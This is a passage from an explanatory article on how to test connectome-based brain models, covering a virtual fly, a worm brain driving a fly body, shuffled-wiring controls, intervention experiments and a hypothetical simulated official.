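3. Eon's software read the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and turned it into commands. Two types of neuron controlled steering and another controlled forward speed. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons.
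4. The controllers converted the commands into joint movements, which changed what the fly sensed next.

The simulated brain could start a walk or a turn, but it did not coordinate the legs. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a living fly coordinates its legs with about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon simulated none of them. Eon compared its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. It also disclosed that its staff had chosen the links between brain and body by hand, somewhat arbitrarily, and that the visual system's activity was "decorative", with little effect on behaviour.

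Andregg credited the fly's accuracy to "only 4 things": the map of connections, the number of synapses in each, which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the integrate-and-fire equation. This list omits the controllers, which already contained a fly's gait. Andregg also did not define behaviour accuracy, so readers could not tell what the model got right 91 per cent of the time.

Critics thought the video would have looked much the same without the connectome. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests replacing the connectome with a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, adds in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the environment may have been so simple that only one action was ever correct. It also argues that the controllers could turn even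 random signals into something like fly behaviour.

That last argument is right about the gait but less convincing about the choice of action. Random signals would not make the fly groom just when dust had landed on it. Eon picked descending neurons that earlier experiments had linked to particular behaviours, and the brain model had to carry activity from the right sensory neurons to the right descending ones. This is a small test of the wiring, because the video showed only a few behaviours and the 2024 model had already reproduced the grooming and feeding responses without a body.

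The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, who thought that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Because Eon had not published the details, Turaga could not tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and the lead author of the 2024 brain model, largely conceded the point. He said it was fair to describe this as "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model instead.

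The Transmitter also reports that Eon joined the parts using deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training for neural networks. Eon, however, describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. The difference matters because a trained link between brain and body can produce much of the behaviour that the brain model is supposed to produce, as a second virtual fly soon showed.

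### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group at the University of Washington posted a study of a fly with the wrong brain. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a model of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body. Worms have no legs and move by wriggling. The model worked as follows:

1. The fly body had 148 sensor readings, covering the angles of its legs and body and how fast they were changing.
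2. A random projection mixed these readings into inputs for the worm's 82 sensory neurons. Each neuron received an arbitrary blend, whether its normal job was to detect touch or to detect chemicals.
3. Activity spread through the worm's 302 neurons. The strength of each connection came from the number of synapses in the connectome, and its sign came from the sending neuron's transmitter. These values were fixed.
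4. A decoder, a separate artificial neural network, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for 42 actuators, the simulated motors in the fly's six legs.
5. The legs moved, the sensor readings changed, and the cycle began again.

Brunton and colleagues trained only the decoder. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for making the legs follow the recorded joint movements of real walking flies. If s stands for the sensor readings, P for the random projection, r for the activity of the worm's neurons, W for their wiring and a for the forces on the legs, the model is roughly

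r(t+1) = F(W·r(t) + P·s(t)),  a(t) = D_θ(r_motor(t))

Here F is the neurons' fixed response and D_θ is the decoder. Training changed θ, the decoder's parameters, but not P, W or F.

The resulting fly walked very realistically, with accurate joint angles and well-coordinated legs. Brunton and colleagues still learned nothing about worms or flies from the model, and they called it "scientifically meaningless".

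A trained decoder can make the wiring nearly irrelevant. Suppose there are two sensor readings, x and y, and good walking requires a force of 3x − y. If one network sends the decoder the signals x + y and x − y, the decoder can add the first to twice the second to get 3x − y. If a differently wired network sends 2x + y and x + y, the decoder can subtract five times the second from four times the first to get the same force. The leg moves identically in both cases. The wiring would matter only if it lost information the decoder needed, for instance by sending x + y twice.

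Engineers call this approach reservoir computing. A fixed network, the reservoir, mixes its inputs and briefly retains traces of them, and training adjusts only the readout. Brunton and colleagues therefore expected that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's.

The same thing could happen with the official. Suppose a company claims to have simulated her brain and connects the simulation to a language model trained on her letters. The combined system refuses bribes in her writing style. The language model could have learned to produce these refusals regardless of what the simulated brain was doing.

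### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 with three reviews. Its editors judged the evidence for the basic claim "solid" but asked for more extensive analysis. All three reviewers thought the paper's warning was worthwhile but found gaps in it.

Brunton and colleagues stated that a random network would do equally well but did not test one. The first reviewer asked them to replace the worm's wiring with a random network, a shuffled version of the same wiring, or some other simple system. Without these comparisons, the sphinx shows that a worm connectome is enough for realistic walking when the decoder is trained, but not that the worm's wiring contributed nothing.

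The second and third reviewers pointed out that walking and wriggling are both rhythmic. The decoder might have exploited a real rhythm generator in the worm's circuits, which would make the model less meaningless than it looks. Brunton and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, reporting that cyclic signals from the stepping legs made the worm's neurons active in cycles. But the legs and the neurons drive each other, so separating the two explanations would take a further experiment, such as cutting off the sensory signals and seeing whether the rhythm continued.

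Walking may also be unusually easy to imitate. The third reviewer suspected that the worm's network would be harder to adapt to a task such as navigating by sight. The first reviewer noted that nobody had measured how complex it is to copy a stretch of recorded behaviour, and that it might not be complex at all.

The third reviewer's last objection was the most important. Brunton and colleagues knew that their model was wrong because they had built it that way. If they had used a fly's brain and connected the sensors correctly, could they have found out from the trained model itself whether it was meaningful?

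### Finding out without knowing the answer

Watching the sphinx walk would not have been enough. How much a passed test should raise our confidence in a model depends on how often wrong models also pass:

odds after the test = odds before × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

Suppose that we give a model a 10 per cent chance of being right and that right models pass a walking test 95 per cent of the time. If wrong models pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance from 10 to about 10.5 per cent. If wrong models pass only 5 per cent of the time, the same pass raises it to about 68 per cent.

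We need negative controls, which are deliberately wrong models put through the same test, to estimate the second probability in that ratio. Watching one model can't provide it. The sphinx is a negative control for studies that train a decoder to make a connectome walk. It passed, so realistic walking is weak evidence in such cases that the brain model is right. The sphinx is a less exact control for Eon's fly, which used hand-chosen links instead of a trained decoder.

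To estimate the first probability, we need positive controls, which are models we know to be right. We can use them to check whether the test rejects correct models, which would make it no more useful than a test that accepts wrong ones.

The second reviewer wondered whether a good model might be identified by its reliance on only a few neurons, since the sphinx used many. This test would be convenient because it requires no comparison with other models. But a wrong model could also pass it, because a decoder could learn to rely on three or four neurons of the wrong animal.

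When a model includes a trained decoder, a fair control needs a new decoder trained from scratch for each network. If someone had shuffled the worm's wiring after training and kept the old decoder, the fly would probably have fallen over, because the decoder had been trained on signals from the original wiring. In the earlier example, a decoder that has learned to add the first signal to twice the second would compute 4x + 3y from the other network instead of 3x − y. The fall would look like evidence for the worm's wiring, but it would only show that the old decoder didn't fit the shuffled network.

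Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, documented a mistake of this kind. The networks had to detect the direction of a moving edge. One had the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and another had random wiring. When both started from settings that had been trained on the fly's wiring, the fly network was clearly ahead after five training steps, with an error of 0.51 against 0.70 for the random network. This lead vanished when both started from the same untrained settings. However, the networks trained for at most ten steps, so the result is weak evidence of how they would compare once fully trained.

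### Shuffled and random wiring

Researchers can scramble a connectome in many ways. They can connect neurons entirely at random, or swap connections so that every neuron keeps its original number of inputs and outputs. They can also restrict the swaps to neurons in the same part of the body or with the same developmental origin. Each method destroys different features of the wiring, so if the real connectome performs better than one scrambled version, that shows only that some of the features lost in that version matter.

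Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, ran several such comparisons with FlyGM, a learned controller whose network follows the wiring of the whole fly brain. The connections between neurons are fixed, but training adjusts the input stage, the output stage, the rule by which neurons update their activity and a set of properties for each neuron. Jin and colleagues first trained FlyGM to imitate an existing walking controller, then improved it with reinforcement learning. They trained other networks the same way and measured each simulated fly's heading error in degrees.

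| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | 3 cm/s, turning at 4 rad/s | 3 cm/s, turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 5.0° | 5.6° | 6.4° | 8.3° |
| FlyGM, all connections equal | 4.9° | 5.9° | 6.9° | 11.0° |
| Rewired, same number of connections per neuron | 7.8° | 7.8° | 9.7° | 13.6° |
| Random wiring | 12.1° | 11.3° | 17.5° | 125.4° |
| Conventional neural network | 6.8° | 7.2° | 8.9° | 13.9° |

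The fly's wiring did best in every condition, so wiring can matter even with a trained decoder. This counts against the expectation that a random network would do just as well, although FlyGM differs from the sphinx in many ways. The differences between wirings were much larger in the sharpest turn than on a straight path, where even random wiring kept the average error to about 12 degrees. This supports the reviewers' suspicion that some kinds of walking are so easy that they don't distinguish good models from bad ones.

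However, the headline comparison of 8.3 degrees against 13.6 isn't quite fair, because FlyGM's connections had different strengths and signs, based on synapse counts and transmitters, while every connection in the rewired network had the same strength. Without that advantage, the gap shrinks from 5.3 degrees to 2.6 (second row of the table). Jin and colleagues did not test a rewired network with varied strengths, so the 2.7-degree difference might come from having varied strengths at all, rather than from the fly's particular strengths.

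Outperforming the controls also doesn't make FlyGM an accurate model of a fly. It learned to walk by imitating a conventional neural network with no fly wiring. It also treats glutamate, a common transmitter, as exciting the receiving neuron, whereas other models of the fly's nervous system treat it as inhibiting. If those models are right, FlyGM walks well even though many of its connections excite neurons they should inhibit. Jin and colleagues did show that the fly's wiring is a good starting point for training a controller.

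Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used no trained parts in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* They simulated the leg circuits of two male flies, with about 10,000 neurons each. They sent input only through a pair of descending neurons known to start forward walking, and read the output from the neurons that drive the leg muscles. They fitted no individual connections and adjusted only three overall settings, in the same way for every network. For comparison, they built 30 rewired networks per fly, in six families, each keeping more of the original structure than the last.

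Rhythm turned out to be common. Nine of the 30 rewired networks for one fly, and 14 of the 30 for the other, were at least as rhythmic as the real wiring. Guan and colleagues also measured how well opposing muscles took turns. A leg joint bends when one group of muscles contracts and straightens when the opposing group does. If e is the activity of the neurons that straighten a joint and f the activity of those that bend it, the score is

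S = average over the joints of −correlation(e, f)

A joint counts as zero if either group is barely active. A score of 1 would mean perfect alternation at every joint, and a negative score means opposing muscles tend to pull at the same time. The real wiring scored 0.31 in one fly and 0.17 in the other. The best rewired networks scored only 0.14 and 0.08.

A more targeted control suggested why. In both flies, neurons that excite one group of muscles tend to inhibit the opposing group, often through an intermediate neuron. Guan and colleagues moved about a quarter of the input from one group to its opponent, while keeping each motor neuron's total excitation and inhibition nearly the same. In the first fly, the score dropped from 0.31 to about −0.08, but the rhythm was as strong as before. Moving inputs within a group had little effect. The second fly's score also fell below zero, although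 the test did not meet some of the criteria Guan and colleagues had set in advance.

A virtual fly's rhythm reveals very little about its wiring. The alternation of its muscles can reveal more, but only when nothing between the neurons and the muscles has been trained. The sphinx's legs were also well coordinated, because the decoder had learned coordination from recordings of flies. Guan and colleagues compared the real wiring with scrambled wiring, not with recordings from a walking fly's motor neurons, so their result shows that the wiring matters in the model but not that the model reproduces the fly.

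Scrambled wiring can also give simulated animals an unfair advantage. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) describes simulated animals that searched for food and evolved over 600 generations. Some had a compressed fly connectome and others had scrambled versions of it. Park detected no difference between them on the main measure, and the connectome did slightly worse in a later comparison. But in the fly, only 0.012 per cent of the output from the smell neurons goes straight to the neurons that command movement. Two standard ways of scrambling raised this to more than 10 per cent, which gave the scrambled animals a more direct path from smelling food to moving. Park recommends reporting such sensory-to-motor paths along with the number of connections per neuron.

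As a similar control, the ministry could ask the company to replace the official's simulated brain with another person's, or with a scrambled one, and retrain the language model each time. If every version still refused bribes in her voice, the refusals would not be evidence about her brain.

### Brains with a known answer

Positive controls are harder to find, because nobody has a brain model that is known to be right. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) states that no validated working model exists even for animals with a few hundred neurons. To get around this, the foundation plans to run a Brain Emulation Challenge, which it was still preparing to launch as of December 2025. Software generates a synthetic brain, in which the organisers know every neuron and connection, and the data that researchers might collect from such a brain. Contestants try to reconstruct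 the brain from the data, and then find out where they went wrong.

A synthetic brain would help answer the reviewer's question in a way that real flies cannot. The organisers could put it in a virtual body, let it walk, and then compare an exact copy of it with several faulty reconstructions to find out which tests tell them apart. If the exact copy and the faulty versions all walked equally well, walking would be a useless test for that kind of fault. The organisers could then try sharp turns, or recordings from inside the network.

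The weakness of this test is that a synthetic brain contains only what its designers put in. If they left out the effects of hormones, a reconstruction method that ignores hormones could get a perfect score and still fail on a real animal. A method might also do well because it shares the designers' assumptions about how neurons work. Failure is therefore more informative than success, because a method that cannot recover a simple artificial brain from clean data is unlikely to recover a real one.

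An easier positive control for tests of behaviour is to record a real fly and replay its movements through the same virtual body. If judges or software reject the replay as unlike a fly, the body or the test is at fault, and that fault may also be why a brain model was rejected.

### Changing the scene

The embodied Turing test is more demanding than a test based on a single video, because judges see the virtual animal in many environments. It adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation.

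Using a variety of environments removes some easy ways to pass the test. Eon's fly met dust, then food, in a setting that may have allowed only one sensible action at a time. A judge could instead present dust and sugar together, put a wall in front of the banana, or offer food to a fly that had just eaten. A script with three rules would soon look wrong in such tests. Eon's model would also have trouble with the fly that had just eaten, because it largely leaves out internal states such as hunger.

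A brain model can look lifelike in one scene and fail in another. In 2026, after researchers released a new connectome covering the male fly's brain and nerve cord, hobbyists posted videos of fly brains apparently playing video games such as Doom and Minecraft. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how these demonstrations worked. In Beat Saber, players slice blocks in time to music. The maker of the fly version acknowledged that it had been overtrained on one track and could not play others. It also made little use of what it saw. Some other projects put a very flexible trained controller on top of the connectome, and Mineault concluded that in these the connectome was "beside the point". Testing the Beat Saber fly on a second song would have revealed its overtraining, but a controller trained on many songs might pass the same test.

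In *FlyJack*, a simulated fly brain plays blackjack. The cards reach the brain as artificial smells, and a trained readout turns the resulting activity into a decision to take another card or stop. The project is described more candidly than most. According to its page, only the readout was trained, the brain activity is replayed from stored simulations, and the leg movements are scripted. The maker could add a negative control by training the same readout on a shuffled brain, or on the smell signals alone.

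A model could still pass the embodied Turing test by imitation, because the judges see only behaviour. A developer who knows which environments the judges use can train the model on all of them. Keeping some environments secret makes this harder, but a flexible model trained on enough recordings may handle a new meadow or arrangement of food because it resembles the old ones. The sphinx would probably pass a test restricted to ordinary walking, and a similar chimera with a larger network and more training data might pass a broader test.

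The Carboncopies Foundation therefore wants evaluators to examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. For example, flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. Evaluators could check whether the same neurons in a model do this, including when the model isn't performing a task. The worm's network in the sphinx has no such ring, so the sphinx would fail this check even if it walked well. Passing would be weaker evidence if the developers had trained their model on recordings from the compass neurons.

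This works because neuroscientists already know what the fly's compass circuit does and where it is. The ministry has no circuit so well understood to check in its model of the official.

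## Do brain models predict what happens when neurons are switched on or off?

Evaluators look for the compass circuit by comparing activity inside a model with activity inside a fly. Two models can both match the fly's activity neuron by neuron but predict different effects from switching off one of those neurons.

Suppose neuron A fires 10 times per second, and neurons B and C always fire at the same rate as A. One modeller proposes a chain, in which A drives B and B drives C. Another proposes a fork, in which A drives B and C directly.

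| Intervention | Chain: A → B → C | Fork: B ← A → C |
|---|---|---|
| None | All fire at 10 | All fire at 10 |
| Silence A | B and C stop | B and C stop |
| Silence B | C stops | C still fires at 10 |
| Activate B while A is silent | C fires | C stays silent |

If B and C copy their input exactly, both models fit any recording equally well, however long it lasts. Silencing B distinguishes them immediately, but silencing A doesn't, because both models predict the same result. An intervention is therefore a useful test only when rival models predict different results.

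Because real neurons are noisy, a long recording might distinguish the chain from the fork. A chance burst of spikes in B reaches C only in the chain. But an unrecorded neuron that sent the same fluctuations to both B and C would make the fork look like a chain. When an experimenter silences B, a hidden neuron no longer controls B's activity, so any change in C must come from B.

The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives a medical example of the same problem. The drug L-DOPA relieves Parkinson's symptoms by raising dopamine, and can also cause headaches. A program might use headaches to predict which patients will improve, but a painkiller would remove the headache without undoing the improvement. A model of the official relies on a similar correlation if it refuses bribes because witnesses are present.

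Neuroscientists often intervene using optogenetics. They genetically modify chosen neurons to make light-sensitive proteins, then use light to switch those neurons on or off.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The brain model inside Eon's virtual fly had already been through tests of this kind. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the fly connectome into a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i was

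w = (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

The sign depended on the transmitter a program had predicted for neuron j. All neurons had the same threshold, 7 millivolts above rest, and the same time constants, which came from earlier work on flies. The 0.275 was the only free parameter.

For example, a spike that arrives through 100 excitatory synapses adds 27.5 millivolts to a neuron's input. That input fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, while the cell's voltage responds with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. That is too little to make the neuron fire, but two such spikes arriving together are enough.

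Shiu and colleagues set the free parameter to 0.275 so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times per second would drive the motor neuron MN9 at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps to extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly a result of calibration, but its predictions about which other neurons take part are not. When they shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 for the real wiring. This comparison somewhat favours the real wiring, because the free parameter was tuned for that wiring.

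They then compared predictions about individual cell types with experiments on flies:

| Experiment | Model's prediction | Cell types | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate the cells | Proboscis extends | 11 | 10 |
| Activate the cells | Proboscis doesn't extend | 95 | 91 |
| Silence the cells, then offer water | Fewer flies extend the proboscis | 6 | 5 |
| Silence the cells, then offer water | No change | 5 | 4 |

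The model did less well at identifying which cells a fly needs for its response to sugar. Earlier experiments had found five such cell types. In the model, silencing three of them reduced MN9's firing by more than 20 per cent, the cut-off Shiu and colleagues used.

Other researchers had suggested that Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, though too weakly to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food. It predicted that bitter-sensing neurons would stop that response completely. Shiu and colleagues confirmed both predictions by activating the neurons in flies.

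Shiu and colleagues tested the same model, unchanged, on the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to a cell called aBN1, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1, and recordings from flies matched this prediction, although someone reading the wiring diagram might expect both groups to activate it. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, and silencing those three allows aBN1 to respond. Shiu and colleagues had not tested that explanation in flies.

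### What the 91 per cent counts

Shiu and colleagues were able to check 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91 per cent agreed. The predictions included whether a cell type responds to sugar and whether silencing it reduces feeding. The 91 per cent figure does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces. It is probably the source of Eon's undefined "91% behavior accuracy".

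Many of the 164 predictions were also easy to get right. The activation experiment accounts for 106 of the 164, and in 92 of those cases the proboscis did not extend, so predicting "no extension" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The model scored 95 per cent and identified 10 of the 14 cell types that caused extension. On the other 58 predictions, its accuracy was 84 per cent.

When Shiu and colleagues lowered or raised the model's free parameter by 30 per cent and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, the model still got 85 and 88 per cent of the predictions right, respectively. The assumption that glutamate inhibits neurons mattered more. If glutamate excites them instead, as in FlyGM, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppress feeding in the model, and the false-positive rate in the activation experiment rises from 1 to 16 per cent.

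The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, internal states such as hunger, and neuropeptides, which are small signalling proteins that can act on distant cells. Its neurons are also silent until something excites them, which explains one of its errors. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis. Phantom inhibits a second cell, which inhibits a third cell that helps to drive MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that activating Phantom in the fly stops the second cell from inhibiting the third. In the model, the second cell is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect.

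The model also wrongly predicted that silencing Usnea, a cell type flies need to respond to sugar, would make little difference. When the team disrupted neuropeptide processing in Usnea alone, flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced. Usnea therefore probably works through a signal that the model doesn't include.

Shiu and colleagues chose feeding and grooming because researchers already knew which sensory neurons start these actions and which neurons carry them out. The model's accuracy on these behaviours is good evidence that synapse counts and signs can be enough to describe short pathways from sensation to movement. It is much weaker evidence that they are enough for courtship or learning, which depend more on internal states and on changes in the brain.

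### Fifty models with the same wiring

All the neurons in Shiu's model have the same electrical properties. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used training to find different properties for each cell type. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome determines which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. Together with gene expression data, it also determines which connections excite and which inhibit. That leaves 734 numbers for training to find, such as how quickly each cell type responds and how strong a single synapse is between each pair of types.

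Lappalainen and colleagues set these numbers by training the network to estimate motion in film clips, without fitting it to any recordings of neurons. A decoder converted the network's activity into an estimate of direction and speed. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, so the decoder, which received only the activity at one moment, could not do it by itself.

Researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared their predictions with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some cells in a fly's visual system respond more to light appearing, and others to light disappearing. The typical prediction across the 50 versions was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was already known. But untrained networks with random settings also got these preferences mostly right, so this success comes mostly from the wiring and from knowing which connections excite and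 which inhibit. Predicting which cells respond to motion in a particular direction also required training.

The 50 versions disagreed about some cells. In a real fly, neurons called T4c respond to upward motion. The versions fell into three groups:

- In one group, T4c cells preferred upward motion. The average error on the training task was 5.297.
- In another, they preferred downward motion, with an average error of 5.316.
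- In the last, they had no preferred direction, with an average error of 5.357.

According to *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026), a network that always reports no motion has an error of 5.77. Against that baseline, the versions with reversed T4c cells were nearly as good at the task as the versions with correct ones, so the task and the wiring together did not determine how the circuit works.

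A well-chosen measurement can settle such a disagreement. In the reversed versions, two cell types that inhibit T4c had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Researchers who record T4c in a fly can discard the versions that get its preferred direction wrong, and the remaining versions also correctly predict the light and dark preferences of the other two cell types.

Lappalainen and colleagues compared their models with recordings of normal activity, not with the effects of silencing cells. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) silenced the T4 cells and the similar T5 cells in each of the 50 versions, then checked whether the output stayed roughly the same for eight test clips. It stayed roughly the same for at most two clips in 40 versions, three or four clips in eight versions, and six clips in two versions. A researcher who had trained only one network might have concluded that motion vision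 depends almost entirely on these cells, or that it hardly needs them. Part of the change in output may also have come from the decoder, because 8 of the 34 cell types it reads are T4 or T5 cells.

Dhawan also tried a stimulus for which the effect of silencing in real flies is known. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern that repeatedly fades from light to dark, and they turn much less when experimenters silence T4 and T5. Dhawan predicted in advance that at least 35 of the 50 versions would indicate motion in the direction that flies turn. Only three did for each of the pattern's two orientations, and none did for both. The models had learned to detect real motion in films, but they did not reproduce this illusion.

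### Activating a worm's neurons one at a time

Roundworm modellers can check their predictions against the signal propagation atlas, which contains thousands of measured responses. To make the atlas, Randi and colleagues recorded from 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron with a laser for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Meanwhile, a microscope tracked the other neurons' calcium levels, which rise when neurons become active.

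In the atlas, 1,310 pairs of neurons, or 6 per cent, met a strict statistical standard for a response. Neurons were more likely to respond if a synapse joined them to the activated neuron, but in a large share of directly connected pairs, activating one neuron reliably had no effect on the other.

A signal can also travel through intermediate neurons, so Randi and colleagues compared the measurements with a simulation that included every path through the connectome. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly. Across all pairs, however, the simulation's predictions were less accurate than predicting the average response every time (R² was below zero).

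Wrong synaptic strengths could have caused this. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without allowing any new connections. This gave the wiring diagram an unfair advantage, because the model was tested on the same data used to fit it. Agreement improved but was still poor, so either the model's equations were wrong or the worm's neurons were communicating in ways that the connectome doesn't show.

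There is good evidence that some signals between neurons travel outside synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides and other substances that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they don't touch. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that mostly lack this kind of release. In normal worms, a neuron called RID strongly activated three types of neuron, even though it has only a few weak synapses onto other cells. Those responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. Across the whole atlas, 53 pairs of neurons showed a response in normal worms but not in mutants, and some of these signals took less than a second.

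The comparison with mutants is important because the lack of a direct synapse between two neurons doesn't prove that they use this kind of signalling. *TWISP*, which describes the strain of worm used for the atlas, reports that activating a neuron called AIYL also activates the two AIM neurons, although no direct connection is known. That signal might have passed through other neurons. Chemical signals also don't fully explain the anatomical model's errors, because the model still predicted the mutants' responses poorly, though better than those of normal worms.

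The atlas has limits as a standard for models. The genetic changes that made the experiment possible slow the worms to an average of about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 in normal worms. Responses also varied between trials, and some changed sign, so no single trial can serve as the standard.

These results are compatible with the success of Shiu's model because the two tests were very different. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about strong pathways from a sense organ to a muscle, while Randi and colleagues asked how large the response would be between nearly any two neurons in the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues cite the worm results as a reason to expect their model to fail where chemical signals outside synapses are important.

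### Which neurons make a fly walk?

In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) used a model to choose which neurons to test. They used connectomes of the fly's nerve cord to simulate 4,604 neurons that control the front legs. Nobody knows the electrical properties of most of these cells, so the researchers drew values at random from plausible ranges and repeated each simulation many times.

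Pugliese and colleagues activated 933 excitatory descending neurons one at a time in their model and scored each from 0 to 1 for how rhythmically the leg's motor neurons fired. Only 37 scored above 0.5. DNg100, which researchers already knew could make even a headless fly walk, was one of the high scorers. Activating it more strongly in the model made the rhythm faster. The researchers tested this in seven headless flies, using light to activate the neuron. Brighter light produced faster stepping, although the difference between the middle and highest brightness was not statistically significant.

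Another high scorer, DNb08, had no known function. When the team activated it in ten headless flies, their legs moved rhythmically, but the flies did not walk. Their legs made searching movements, like those of an insect that has lost contact with the ground. The model had predicted a rhythm but could not predict the kind of movement.

Pugliese and colleagues then deleted neurons from the simulation one by one for as long as the rhythm survived. In 62 per cent of runs this led to the same three cells, which they call E1, E2 and I1. The circuit works as follows:

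1. DNg100 excites E1, which excites E2.
2. E2 excites I1 after a short delay.
3. I1 inhibits both E1 and E2, so their activity falls.
4. With less input from E2, I1 becomes quiet, and E1 starts the next cycle.

In the full simulation, silencing either E1 or E2 stopped the rhythm, but silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory cells took over. The prediction about E1 and E2 is the most informative one in the study, because if a fly kept stepping without them, the proposed circuit would be wrong or incomplete. Pugliese and colleagues had not tested it, because nobody had yet bred flies in which light could silence only those cells.

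In an independent study, researchers watched headless flies walk with little or no feedback from their legs, then traced the wiring downstream of descending neurons that start or stop walking. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) reports that they found a network of five neurons, one of which is also in the three-cell circuit. The simulated circuit failed to coordinate the left and right legs, and some muscles that a walking fly uses stayed inactive.

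The experiments support the model's choice of neurons more than its account of walking, because Guan and colleagues found that many rewired networks can also produce a rhythm. Both descending neurons that Pugliese and colleagues tested had high scores, so the results can't show how often activating a low-scoring neuron would also move the legs. The simulation gave 455 neurons a score of zero, and activating some of them in flies would be a useful negative control.

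### Swapping activity between two runs

Researchers can intervene more precisely on an artificial network than on an animal, because they can read and overwrite any value inside the network. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as their explanation of the network predicts.

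Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it adds the first two, stores the subtotal in a particular group of units, and then adds the third. The network outputs 6 when given 1, 2 and 3, and 16 when given 4, 5 and 7. A researcher repeats the first run but replaces the activity of those units with their activity from the second run, when the subtotal was 9. If the claim is right, the network should add 3 to 9 and output 12. If the units instead stored the sum of the last two numbers, it would add 1 to 12 and output 13. If the units played no part, the output would still be 6.

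The same method could test an explanation of why a learned model of the official refuses bribes. Suppose its developers say that certain units represent its judgement that an offer is improper, and that this judgement causes the refusal. They could copy the activity of those units from a run about an ordinary invoice into a run about a bribe. If the model still refused, either the units do not represent the judgement or something else also causes the refusal.

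Dhawan applied a version of this to the fly vision models, replacing the current through one type of connection with the current it had carried during a different clip. Dhawan also tried two other methods, removing the current completely and replacing it with its average over other clips. For each model and each method, Dhawan listed the 20 connection types with the largest effect on motion detection. On average, only six or seven appeared on all three of a model's lists. Which parts of a network seem important therefore depends on how the researcher alters them.

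A poor choice of replacement can make an impossible explanation look right. In another test, Dhawan replaced most connections with their average current during the same clip. The few left intact, typically four or five, then seemed to be enough for motion detection in 16 of 20 cases. But in 13 of those 16, the intact connections contained no path from the eye to the output, and the averages had carried information about the clip into the network.

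The Transmitter describes a related problem, in which an intervention wrongly suggests that a function depends on a particular part of a network. It adds that a simplified description can fit a network's behaviour on familiar data but fail on new data. A successful swap therefore supports an explanation only for the inputs that the researcher tried. Even if a swap showed that the model refuses because of a judgement about bribery, the official might refuse for a different reason.

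### Interventions that nobody can try

Testing neurons one at a time can miss important neurons that have backups, such as I1 in the walking model. According to The Transmitter, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case.

Testing even small combinations of neurons soon becomes impractical. At one test every 30 seconds, an experimenter could activate each of the worm's 302 neurons once in about two and a half hours. Activating every pair would take 16 days, and every group of three more than four years. In a fly with about 156,000 neurons, testing every pair once would take over 11,000 years.

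Predictions, in contrast, are easy to make. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in 2026, used the wiring to estimate how strongly each neuron in a fly influences every other, producing about 24 billion scores. The scores don't distinguish excitation from inhibition, and the paper calls them "no substitute for experiments". Different calculations can also give conflicting predictions. Some analyses of the fly connectome found short paths between almost any two neurons, so a signal might reach most of the brain. In the model in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, however, activity mostly stays within small, separate groups of neurons. Experimenters could focus on the neurons where such predictions differ most.

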